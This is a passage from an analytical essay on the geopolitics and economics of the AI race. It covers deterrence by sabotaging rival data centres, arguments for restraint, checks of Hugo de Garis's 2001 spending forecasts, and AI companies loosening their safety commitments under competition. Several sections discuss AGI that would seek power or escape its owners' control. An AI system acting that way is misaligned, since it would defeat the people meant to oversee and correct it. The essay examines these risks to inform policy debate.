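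This reasoning depends on replaceability, the idea that the careful company only does what somebody else would have done at about the same time. A careful lorry driver who takes a job at a haulage firm keeps a reckless driver out of the cab without adding a lorry to the road. But if she starts her own firm and competitors buy more lorries to keep up, the roads may become more dangerous however well she drives. Similarly, suppose other companies would take ten years to build advanced AI if the careful company stayed out of the race, but eight if it joined. Joining then leaves everyone two fewer years to prepare, and the company's better safeguards have to outweigh that loss.

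The simultaneous inventions that Barnett and colleagues collected are some evidence for replaceability, but the recent history of AI is evidence against it. Aschenbrenner points out that Google had not yet made an intense bet on AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that a year and a half later it was putting up "a very serious fight". Google might well have done this eventually, but OpenAI probably made it hurry. Aschenbrenner expected American advances, soaring revenues and giant data centres to alert Beijing to what it was missing in the same way. On his own account, American racing would help to create the Chinese effort that is supposed to justify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that a country can influence whether its opponent does, which leads to the argument that racing is self-defeating.

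A defender can say that all this is in the past. One more company hardly speeds up the half-dozen that are already competing, and if one of them left, the others would still know that advanced AI was worth pursuing. I think that is largely right, so the argument justifies staying in the race better than it justifies having started it.

Amodei relied on replaceability again in September when he said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as The Straits Times reported. Sacks is right that a company can prevent harm from its own models, but slowing down alone would not prevent harm from other companies' models, which also worried Amodei. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,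 supported Amodei's call, which they might not have done if Anthropic had been a minor company. This is some evidence that being at the frontier brings influence, although Amodei did not persuade Trump.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states will compete over AI but deny that any of them can safely try to win outright. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who later warned about losing control. The three reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

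They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. A congressional commission recommended something close to this in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. China could see such a project by satellite. If the Americans lost control of their system, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would be powerless against them. Either way, China would have good reason to wreck the project before it was finished, just as the United States would have good reason to wreck a Chinese one.

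The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. A state would begin by spying on its rival's developers. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and a hostile insider could still get in.

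The threat applies only to what they call destabilising projects. Countries could go on selling AI services, building drones and making their own chips. They most want to deter projects in which AI systems do all the AI research and improve their own successors. They think a state that did this at full speed would very probably lose control of the AI, but might accept even a double-digit percentage chance of disaster if the alternative were defeat. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

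The threat of sabotage reduces the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff falls from the earlier 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, even if both countries remain as selfish as before.

Deciding when to sabotage a rival's project is difficult. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a data centre is for, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should agree in advance on what counts as destabilising and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. These inspections look like the verification that they say a moratorium lacks. They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspectors, which a voluntary pause does not. That is plausible,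 but the inspections would still have to work.

Sabotage could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and Aschenbrenner thought the incentive to strike first would be tremendous. The proposed safeguards are using cyberattacks before bombs, putting data centres far from cities, and making sure each side knows how the other will respond. These would limit the damage from a deliberate attack, but would help less with a mistaken one, where a government sees a training run fail and cannot tell whether an enemy or a software bug caused it.

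Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff already exists and that states only have to recognise it. Trump does not seem to have recognised it. He has repeatedly told the world that whoever wins AI wins, whereas a leader who expected sabotage would have reason to play down any attempt at dominance.

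## The case that the race is a choice

People who favour restraint argue that the winner of a race could not control what it had built, that racing would endanger a country even if the winner could, and that governments race partly because people keep telling them they are in a race. These claims often appear together, but none depends on the others. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control, for example, can still believe that a race to build it might start a nuclear war.

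### A prize the winner cannot keep

The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. It would choose its own steps towards a goal, and its makers could not predict those steps by reading the enormous set of numbers in its neural network. A country that relied on such a system for its defence would be like a small kingdom that hires a foreign army much stronger than its own and is safe only as long as that army is content to serve.

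If this is right, there is nothing to win, but it depends on Aguirre's unproven claim that superhuman AI would be "inherently uncontrollable". Those racing can also point out that much of the benefit comes earlier, from systems that earn money or plan operations while people still control them. Aguirre largely agrees, and wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, which would avoid combining all three properties. He thinks such tools could deliver most of what people hope for from AGI, including new medicines. But under the kind of competition Hendrycks described, customers may well prefer tools that ask for human approval less often.

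Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more modestly that even if the winner kept control, its lead might be too small to dominate anyone. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival can stay close by stealing the leader's model or training its own on the leader's outputs. They rate AI companies' security in 2025 at about two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

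This reasoning should also reassure the country in second place, which has much less to fear from losing if it expects to stay one level behind. Its proponents don't consider it conclusive, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a short lead into a long one.

### Accepting the racer's premises

By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning a race to superintelligence would bring a real advantage. They argue that the assumptions that make the race look necessary also imply that it would be extremely dangerous for any country that joins it.

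Katzke and Futerman begin by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and increase military power before rivals could catch up or intervene. Supporters of racing can reject this assumption and still argue that a lead in AI might be worth having, as a lead in jet engines is, without being decisive. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not apply to this view, which they accept is a different position and considered the dominant one in American politics in 2024.

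Katzke and Futerman also assume that states understand what superintelligence could do and want above all to survive. Someone who favors racing could answer that China does not understand this yet. They reply that America would then have nobody to race against. That reply is too hasty, because a head start is most useful before the other side has noticed. Aschenbrenner, who thought China had not yet grasped the importance of superintelligence, could accept everything they say on this point and still want America to hurry.

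They derive three dangers from these premises, and the first is war. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. America could avoid an attack if it could hide the project, or if China did not understand it or expected to win the race itself. But a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and if China expected to win, the race would be so close that America would have no time to be careful. Spying does not help either, because if China can steal the research, America gains little, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

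Anyone in the race can reasonably doubt that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) partly agree, noting that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The danger of such an attack therefore probably depends on how obvious it is that one side is about to win.

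The same premises make loss of control a danger, because a machine that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would also have had to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests that tell a developer when to stop, which are of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

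The best reply in favor of racing is that these are reasons for nobody to build superintelligence, but they don't help a country whose rival will build it anyway. Katzke and Futerman concede the point with an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds it, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would make holding back the safer choice.

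Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a long lead could use some of it to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the country's leaders would want to, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

The remaining danger is that a successful project would destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would become much easier. This is a strong objection to racing for the sake of democracy. It is a weaker reason to expect governments to hold back, because the people who decide to race may also be the ones who would gain the power, which makes the harm to everyone else in the country another externality.

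Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by revising, in three steps, the payoffs in the previous section:

| | Neither races | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
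| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy at the third row. It stops being strictly dominant there, but a country in that row still never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races. The game becomes an assurance game only in the last row, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. A racer would dispute this step, because the extra value comes from cooperation that the racer does not expect to work.

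The last row makes restraint much more robust. If its choice did not affect the rival's, a country would do better to hold back unless it thought the rival more than two-thirds likely to race. In the earlier assurance game, that threshold was one-fifth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but in general, the more both sides stand to gain from restraint, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back.

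### Talking a race into existence

Talk of an AI race could create one, if each government speeds up because it has heard that the other is speeding up. A rumour can make a sound bank fail in the same way. Depositors who hear that others are withdrawing their money rush to withdraw their own, and the bank runs out of cash.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the rhetoric and risks of an AI race in 2018. In his later *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of those actors stand to gain from the story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues compare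 this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat to get the policies they wanted.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models for anyone to download. Some of this evidence is now out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's models had gone offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be an odd decision if the two countries were racing.

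In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, though a government racing in secret might look much the same. Chinese companies are also more ambitious than Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion might suggest. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but it shows that the goal is not purely American.

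Even if the story is false, it's unclear how much harm it does. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to respond to American products and revenues, which it would notice regardless of rhetoric. If he is right, milder language would make little difference to China. The effect on American policy is easier to see, because opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, regularly cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

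### What people are asking for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. Roussel and colleagues list Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. They also cite a poll conducted for the institute in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

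A ban on superintelligence would still allow AI that only matched skilled people, but Aguirre would stop development sooner. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, backed by controls built into the chips. He also wants developers to be strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

People working at AI companies ask for less. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs a rival company. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole field, and they want an international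 effort to develop these tools. As thezvi points out, they are not calling for a slowdown now.

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" went further in September by calling for a slowdown, though not a stop. In January he had described humanity's coming encounter with powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). That is consistent with wanting a slowdown if he meant that the encounter will happen eventually. But he and the Future of Life Institute still disagree about whether the development of superintelligence should stop.

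### If only one side stops

The strongest objection to restraint is that only the careful would stop. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). The same objection applies to companies. If the three most cautious of five laboratories stopped, the other two would set the pace of development, and the people most likely to notice a problem would no longer be involved.

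Roussel and colleagues include this possibility, which they call subversion, in a model of two states. The leader fears a catastrophe and is far enough ahead to pause. The follower is less afraid and sees the pause as its only real chance of winning, so it races. A long lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to pause, but more tempting for the follower to keep racing.

Supporters of restraint can reply that they mostly want coordinated action. The employees want an international effort, and Amodei says voluntary action by one company would not be enough. Pethokoukis's objection is a good one against a country stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a coordinated slowdown, which could still fail for other reasons, such as cheating.

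Whether two states would keep to a joint pause depends in the model on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

- If both states think a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, they race.
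- Between about 1.6 and 9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- Above about 9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

The middle range is an assurance game, and most people would surely put human extinction well above that range. But the 15% is a rough figure based on expert surveys, and the outcome depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the international safety summits and new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. Trump has since called the warnings a hoax, which counts heavily against their view. Aguirre and Dung also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their arguments.

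A model of two states also leaves out other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If each of 72 projects independently had a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that its system was safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be about 77%. Far fewer than 72 could afford to build superintelligence today, which makes an agreement more practical for now. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. If so, a ban could delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, but probably not forever.

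They see more promise in joint safety research, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A country could even contribute on its own by publishing what it learns about keeping AI under control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

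## Forecasts of spending on brain-based computing, checked

All three views assume that a great deal of money is at stake. In 2001 Hugo de Garis forecast how much, and by what date. That date has passed, so his forecast is one of the few parts of the argument that anyone can check against records.

### Two forecasts from the same year

In his essay of 26 February 2001, de Garis wrote that "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year worldwide" would go into the brain-based computing market within 10 to 20 years (2011 to 2021). In the book manuscript he finished that year, he estimated that the brain-building industry would be worth "about a trillion dollars a year worldwide" in 20 years. The essay's figure is at least 200 times the manuscript's. In his 2008 paper, de Garis gave no figure and predicted only that the industry would eventually become the world's largest.

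The essay's figure of $200 trillion was never plausible. World output was $33.6 trillion in 2001 and $97.5 trillion in 2021, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, so the figure is about six times the output of 2001 and twice that of 2021. De Garis wrote that artificial brains would do most of the work, and he may have expected them to make the world far richer. But even if brain-based computing had taken up half of the whole economy by 2021, an extraordinary share, world output would have had to reach $400 trillion. That would have required growth of about 13% a year for 20 years, while actual growth was about 5.5% a year, including inflation.

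The figure may have been a slip. An abstract for a talk by de Garis from about 1997, on the website of George Mason University's Krasnow Institute, also predicts a trillion-dollar industry in 20 years. So a trillion was his usual estimate, and the essay is the exception. If he had meant to write "hundreds of billions", the essay would roughly agree with the rest. But his intention isn't clear from the text, and he used the larger figure to support the claim that artilects are probably inevitable.

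The fairer test is whether the world was spending a trillion dollars a year, or 1% of its output, on brain-based computing by about 2021. The answer depends on what counts, and at least three kinds of spending fit the term, some much better than others.

### Chips that imitate neurons

The closest fit is neuromorphic computing, hardware whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. In an interview in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, who works on this hardware at the University of Manchester, explains two of its principles. First, its processors sleep until spikes arrive, much as a neuron mostly waits for a spike, a brief electrical pulse, from another neuron. Second, it keeps information close to where it is used. An ordinary computer fetches data from a separate memory and sends the results back, whereas the brain stores information in the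 same connections it uses to process it.

Both principles save energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while one of Nvidia's latest AI chips draws about 1,000, according to *Živčne procesne enote*, an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor.

The hardware has progressed. Manchester's SpiNNaker supercomputer has a million processors and simulates networks of spiking neurons. In 2025 Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, which they call the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer. Pereira (2025) reported in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* that it simulates billions of neurons on roughly the power a household uses. Intel's Loihi chips place the memory for millions of synapses beside the circuits that use it.

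Very little brain-based computing hardware is for sale. The review *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* describes Loihi as research-grade and places fully analogue chips only about halfway along the usual scale from basic idea to working product. It cites Yole Group, a market research firm, which estimated that the world spent $28 million on neuromorphic sensing and computing in 2024 and forecast $822 million by 2029 and $8.3 billion by 2034. Spending would have to nearly double every year for five years to reach the 2029 figure.

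Another review, *Photonic‐Enabled Energy‐Efficient Transparent Neuromorphic Computing Devices*, quotes a market estimate of $4.2 billion for 2022, growing by 21.2% a year. At that rate the market would have been worth about $6.2 billion in 2024, some 220 times Yole's estimate for the same year. Yole's count includes sensors as well as computers, so a narrow definition does not explain its low figure. The higher estimate may include ordinary chips that run brain-like software. Estimates that disagree this much are poor measurements of the market, and forecasts based on them are even less reliable. Even the higher estimate is well under 1% of a trillion dollars.

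### Public brain projects

De Garis also hoped for government money. In the manuscript he dreamed of national projects "paying billions of dollars to build artificial brains", one each for Japan, America, Europe and China. In his plan for the Japanese project, described in the Krasnow abstract, 2,000 engineers would build a brain out of ten million small neural networks between 2000 and 2005.

Governments later started large brain projects. The European Union's Human Brain Project cost roughly €600 million over ten years from 2013. The American BRAIN Initiative, which began the same year, has received a few billion dollars in total. China's brain project started in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan (some $750 million) for its first five years. SyNAPSE, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent over $100 million on neuromorphic chips from 2008. The four projects' highest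 annual spending adds up to around a billion dollars, a thousandth of what de Garis predicted.

Most of this money also went to work other than brain-based computing. The BRAIN Initiative mainly pays for tools to record and map the activity of neurons, in the hope of treating brain disease. The Human Brain Project did set out to simulate a human brain in a computer, and it supported SpiNNaker, but it ended in 2023 without achieving that simulation. China's project covers brain disease and basic research as well as brain-inspired computing.

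SyNAPSE came closest to what de Garis wanted. The review *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* credits it with speeding up the development of neuromorphic chips. Its best-known result was IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, which had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on 65 milliwatts, about as much as a small indicator light. But The Ritz Herald's *Decoding the Brain* reports that TrueNorth is no longer in production.

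De Garis himself got much less. His 2008 paper describes the China-Brain Project, which he directed at Xiamen University, as a four-year project with a budget of 3 million yuan, then a little over $400,000.

### The brain he promised

De Garis's forecasts about his own work are a useful check on his other forecasts, because he knew that work better than anyone. In 1993 he began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Other researchers laughed, since most of them were working with tens or hundreds of neurons.

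He evolved small networks instead of designing them. A computer generated about a hundred networks at random and tested each one on a task. It then copied the best with small random changes, and repeated this until one did the task well. His engineers built a special machine that could do all this in a few seconds. Each network had about a thousand neurons and did one small job, such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. People would then connect up to 64,000 networks by hand to make a brain.

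By 2001 four of these machines existed. Each cost $500,000 and could handle 75 million neurons. De Garis called this "only one order of magnitude off". The forecast missed by a factor of 13, which is respectable given that other researchers had found it ludicrous. But his team had not yet connected the networks into a brain, and doing so would take several years. He admitted that the networks did not always evolve the way the team wanted, or even at all, and that no theory explained how to improve them.

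The Krasnow abstract had promised the machine would evolve the networks in 1998, to control a life-sized robot kitten. According to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, the project never produced a working robot control system, and his former laboratory in Japan ended it in February 2001. A wiki is a weak source, but its account fits de Garis's own writing. In an essay that same month, he promised a billion neurons in about four years. Seven years later he was starting on a brain of 15,000 networks, fewer than a quarter as many as he had planned in 2001.

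De Garis was fairly good at predicting how much hardware he would have but bad at predicting what he could do with it. The essay concedes that speed and size are only prerequisites for intelligence. Darwin Monkey supports this, since it has more neurons than de Garis ever promised but is not one of the machines that Amodei and Altman are worried about.

### Neural networks on graphics chips

They do worry about artificial neural networks, which borrow more loosely from the brain. An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. De Garis used networks of this general kind for his doctorate, with 16 neurons and 256 weights, while the largest language models have around a trillion weights.

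De Garis could therefore claim these networks as brain-based computing, but only on a generous reading. Monitor calls their resemblance to the brain very superficial, because they exist only as software and run on conventional chips. De Garis also expected progress to come from neuroscience, with molecule-sized robots exploring the brain, scientists working out how it produces intelligence, and engineers copying the result. AI developers have instead made much of their progress by training bigger networks on more data.

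On this reading, the spending is enormous. The most widely quoted estimates come from Gartner, a firm that sells research to buyers of technology. It has raised them repeatedly, as its forecasts of September 2025 (Gartner (2025)), May 2026 (Gartner (2026)) and November 2026 (Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*) show:

| Date of forecast | AI spending in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 |
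|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | nearly $1.5 trillion | over $2 trillion | – |
| May 2026 | $1.76 trillion | $2.60 trillion | $3.49 trillion |
| November 2026 | – | $2.75 trillion | $4.05 trillion |

The best single estimate for 2026 is therefore about $2.75 trillion, but Gartner counts AI built into smartphones and personal computers, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Gartner* points out. Many people who buy a new phone aren't buying it for the AI. Gartner also counts both AI servers and the fees customers pay to rent computing power, so it may count some of the same machines twice. Between September 2025 and May 2026, it raised its estimate of 2025 spending on AI services from $283 billion to $436 billion. Most of 2025 was over when it made the first estimate, so at least part of the increase probably comes from a change in what it counts.

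Narrower measures give much smaller totals. Gartner puts spending on servers designed for AI at $528 billion in 2026 and expects $957 billion in 2027. Spending on generative models, which write text or make images, is $28 billion in 2026, about 1% of the broader total.

By the broad count, the manuscript's trillion dollars a year looks like a good forecast that came true a few years late. Spending was almost certainly far below a trillion in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, but well over it in 2025. The essay's figure of $200 trillion is far too high by any count. It is more than 30 times the $6.37 trillion that Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend on information technology of every kind in 2026.

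### Why the money went elsewhere

Graphics chips had customers before anyone wanted them for AI. Their makers designed them to draw video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and millions of players paid for each improvement. Training a neural network requires this too, so when researchers discovered how well large networks worked, they could already buy suitable chips in a shop.

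Neuromorphic designers had no such market and knew this was a problem. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, from 2013, estimated that the chips for a human-scale artificial cortex would cost about $20 million, far too much for a household. It noted that commercial demand had driven the progress of ordinary digital processors, and urged designers to put their technology into commercial products so they could "ride this powerful economic 'engine' rather than pull".

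Neuromorphic chips are also harder to use. Rhodes says that keeping memory beside the processor limits which algorithms a machine can run, and that the brain is hard to use as a blueprint because so much about it is unknown. A graphics chip wastes energy multiplying zeros, but it can run almost any network a researcher thinks of. Each success with graphics chips brought more money for them and their software, which left neuromorphic chips further behind.

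This could still change, since electricity is becoming a serious constraint. According to TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?*, data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, but neuromorphic chips are unlikely to replace graphics chips there and are instead a parallel approach. They save the most energy when there is little to process, as in a sensor that waits all day for movement. In January 2025, 23 researchers published a plan in *Nature* for building much larger neuromorphic systems (Patringenaru (2025), in *Unlocking the Brain's Secret*), which suggests that funding was not arriving without such efforts.

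### What a wrong number does to the argument

De Garis's economic argument depends on a prize large enough to make companies accept serious risks, whichever technology it comes from, and $2.75 trillion a year is more than enough. His mistake even gives some support to the view that advanced AI is inevitable, because it suggests that a ban on one route may simply shift the money to another. If a government had believed him and banned neuromorphic chips in 2001, it would have given up some interesting research and done almost nothing to slow AI.

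The mistake does more damage to his advice, which was to carry on for now and decide once artificial brains began to look threatening. Someone who followed it by watching the brain-building industry would have seen a market worth between millions and a few billion dollars in 2024, and might have concluded they had plenty of time. People who want to decide later need to know which industry to watch, and even a specialist picked the wrong one in 2001.

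The size of the forecast also affects whether "inevitable" is the right word. Nobody could close an industry worth $200 trillion a year, because it would be most of the economy. Gartner's estimate for 2026 is $2.75 trillion, about 2.6% of what the world produced in 2023. Governments already control other very large industries. Drug companies sell well over a trillion dollars' worth of medicines a year, and they still need permission before putting a new one on the market.

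De Garis also expected the money to come from households that had bought robots and grown attached to them. In May 2026, John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said that technology companies had driven most AI spending so far and that other businesses had "yet to really flex their spending potential". Much of the $2.75 trillion is therefore being spent in the expectation of future customers, largely as capital expenditure by a few very large firms. If those customers don't arrive, the spending could fall quickly. That would be much less likely in an industry that millions of households already depended on.

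## Whether commercial pressure can be resisted

AI companies are spending now in the hope of winning customers later. To win them, each company needs a model at least as good as its rivals', which seems to leave little room to slow down for safety.

Buyers can often switch from one company's model to another's by changing a few lines of code, so a company that falls behind may lose sales quickly. No model stays ahead for long. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models on a common set of tests. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both.

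Companies also have to pay for capacity before they have customers for it, because they must order chips and data centres well before they can use them. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, up 77% on 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

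The revenue figures are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised revenue is a recent month or so of sales scaled up to a full year, so a company will earn that much only if those sales last.

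Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. The chips lose about $38 million in value every week, so leaving them idle for six weeks wastes about $230 million. The company can avoid some of this loss by using the chips to serve customers instead of training new models. A bigger worry is that a rival will release something better in those six weeks, and that investors who paid for rapid growth will then sell.

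### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause AI development if necessary. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sorted models into safety levels and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic revised the policy in 2024 and reaffirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

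The company dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of pressure it expected, before any rival had taken advantage of a pause.

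Two of the remaining commitments could require a delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which in February meant roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

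In the second commitment, Anthropic acts like a player in an assurance game and offers to hold back if everyone else does. But the commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive or careless company releases Anthropic from it. When rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, Anthropic promises no delay.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies competition as the main reason for the change, but in a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were already available.

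Some of the safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for such security might have waited for years. This is a fair reason to rewrite a promise, but Anthropic could have accepted a long wait instead, and its decision not to is hard to explain without competition. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

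The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments do not cover. This is weaker than a promise, because a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on it, and Anthropic's leaders would have to make the decision just when a pause would hurt the company most.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on its rivals' conduct. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the accompanying announcement, put this more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

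OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It could then lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it told the public, and if its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are less strict than they look. The one about overall risk is easiest to meet when the rule applies, because a second model that will help anyone make a weapon adds little danger if a rival already sells one. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also gives little protection. If the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle let its own drop from 95% to 65% and still comply. The duty to tell the public probably matters most, because it gives customers and governments a chance to object.

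### What the companies stopped

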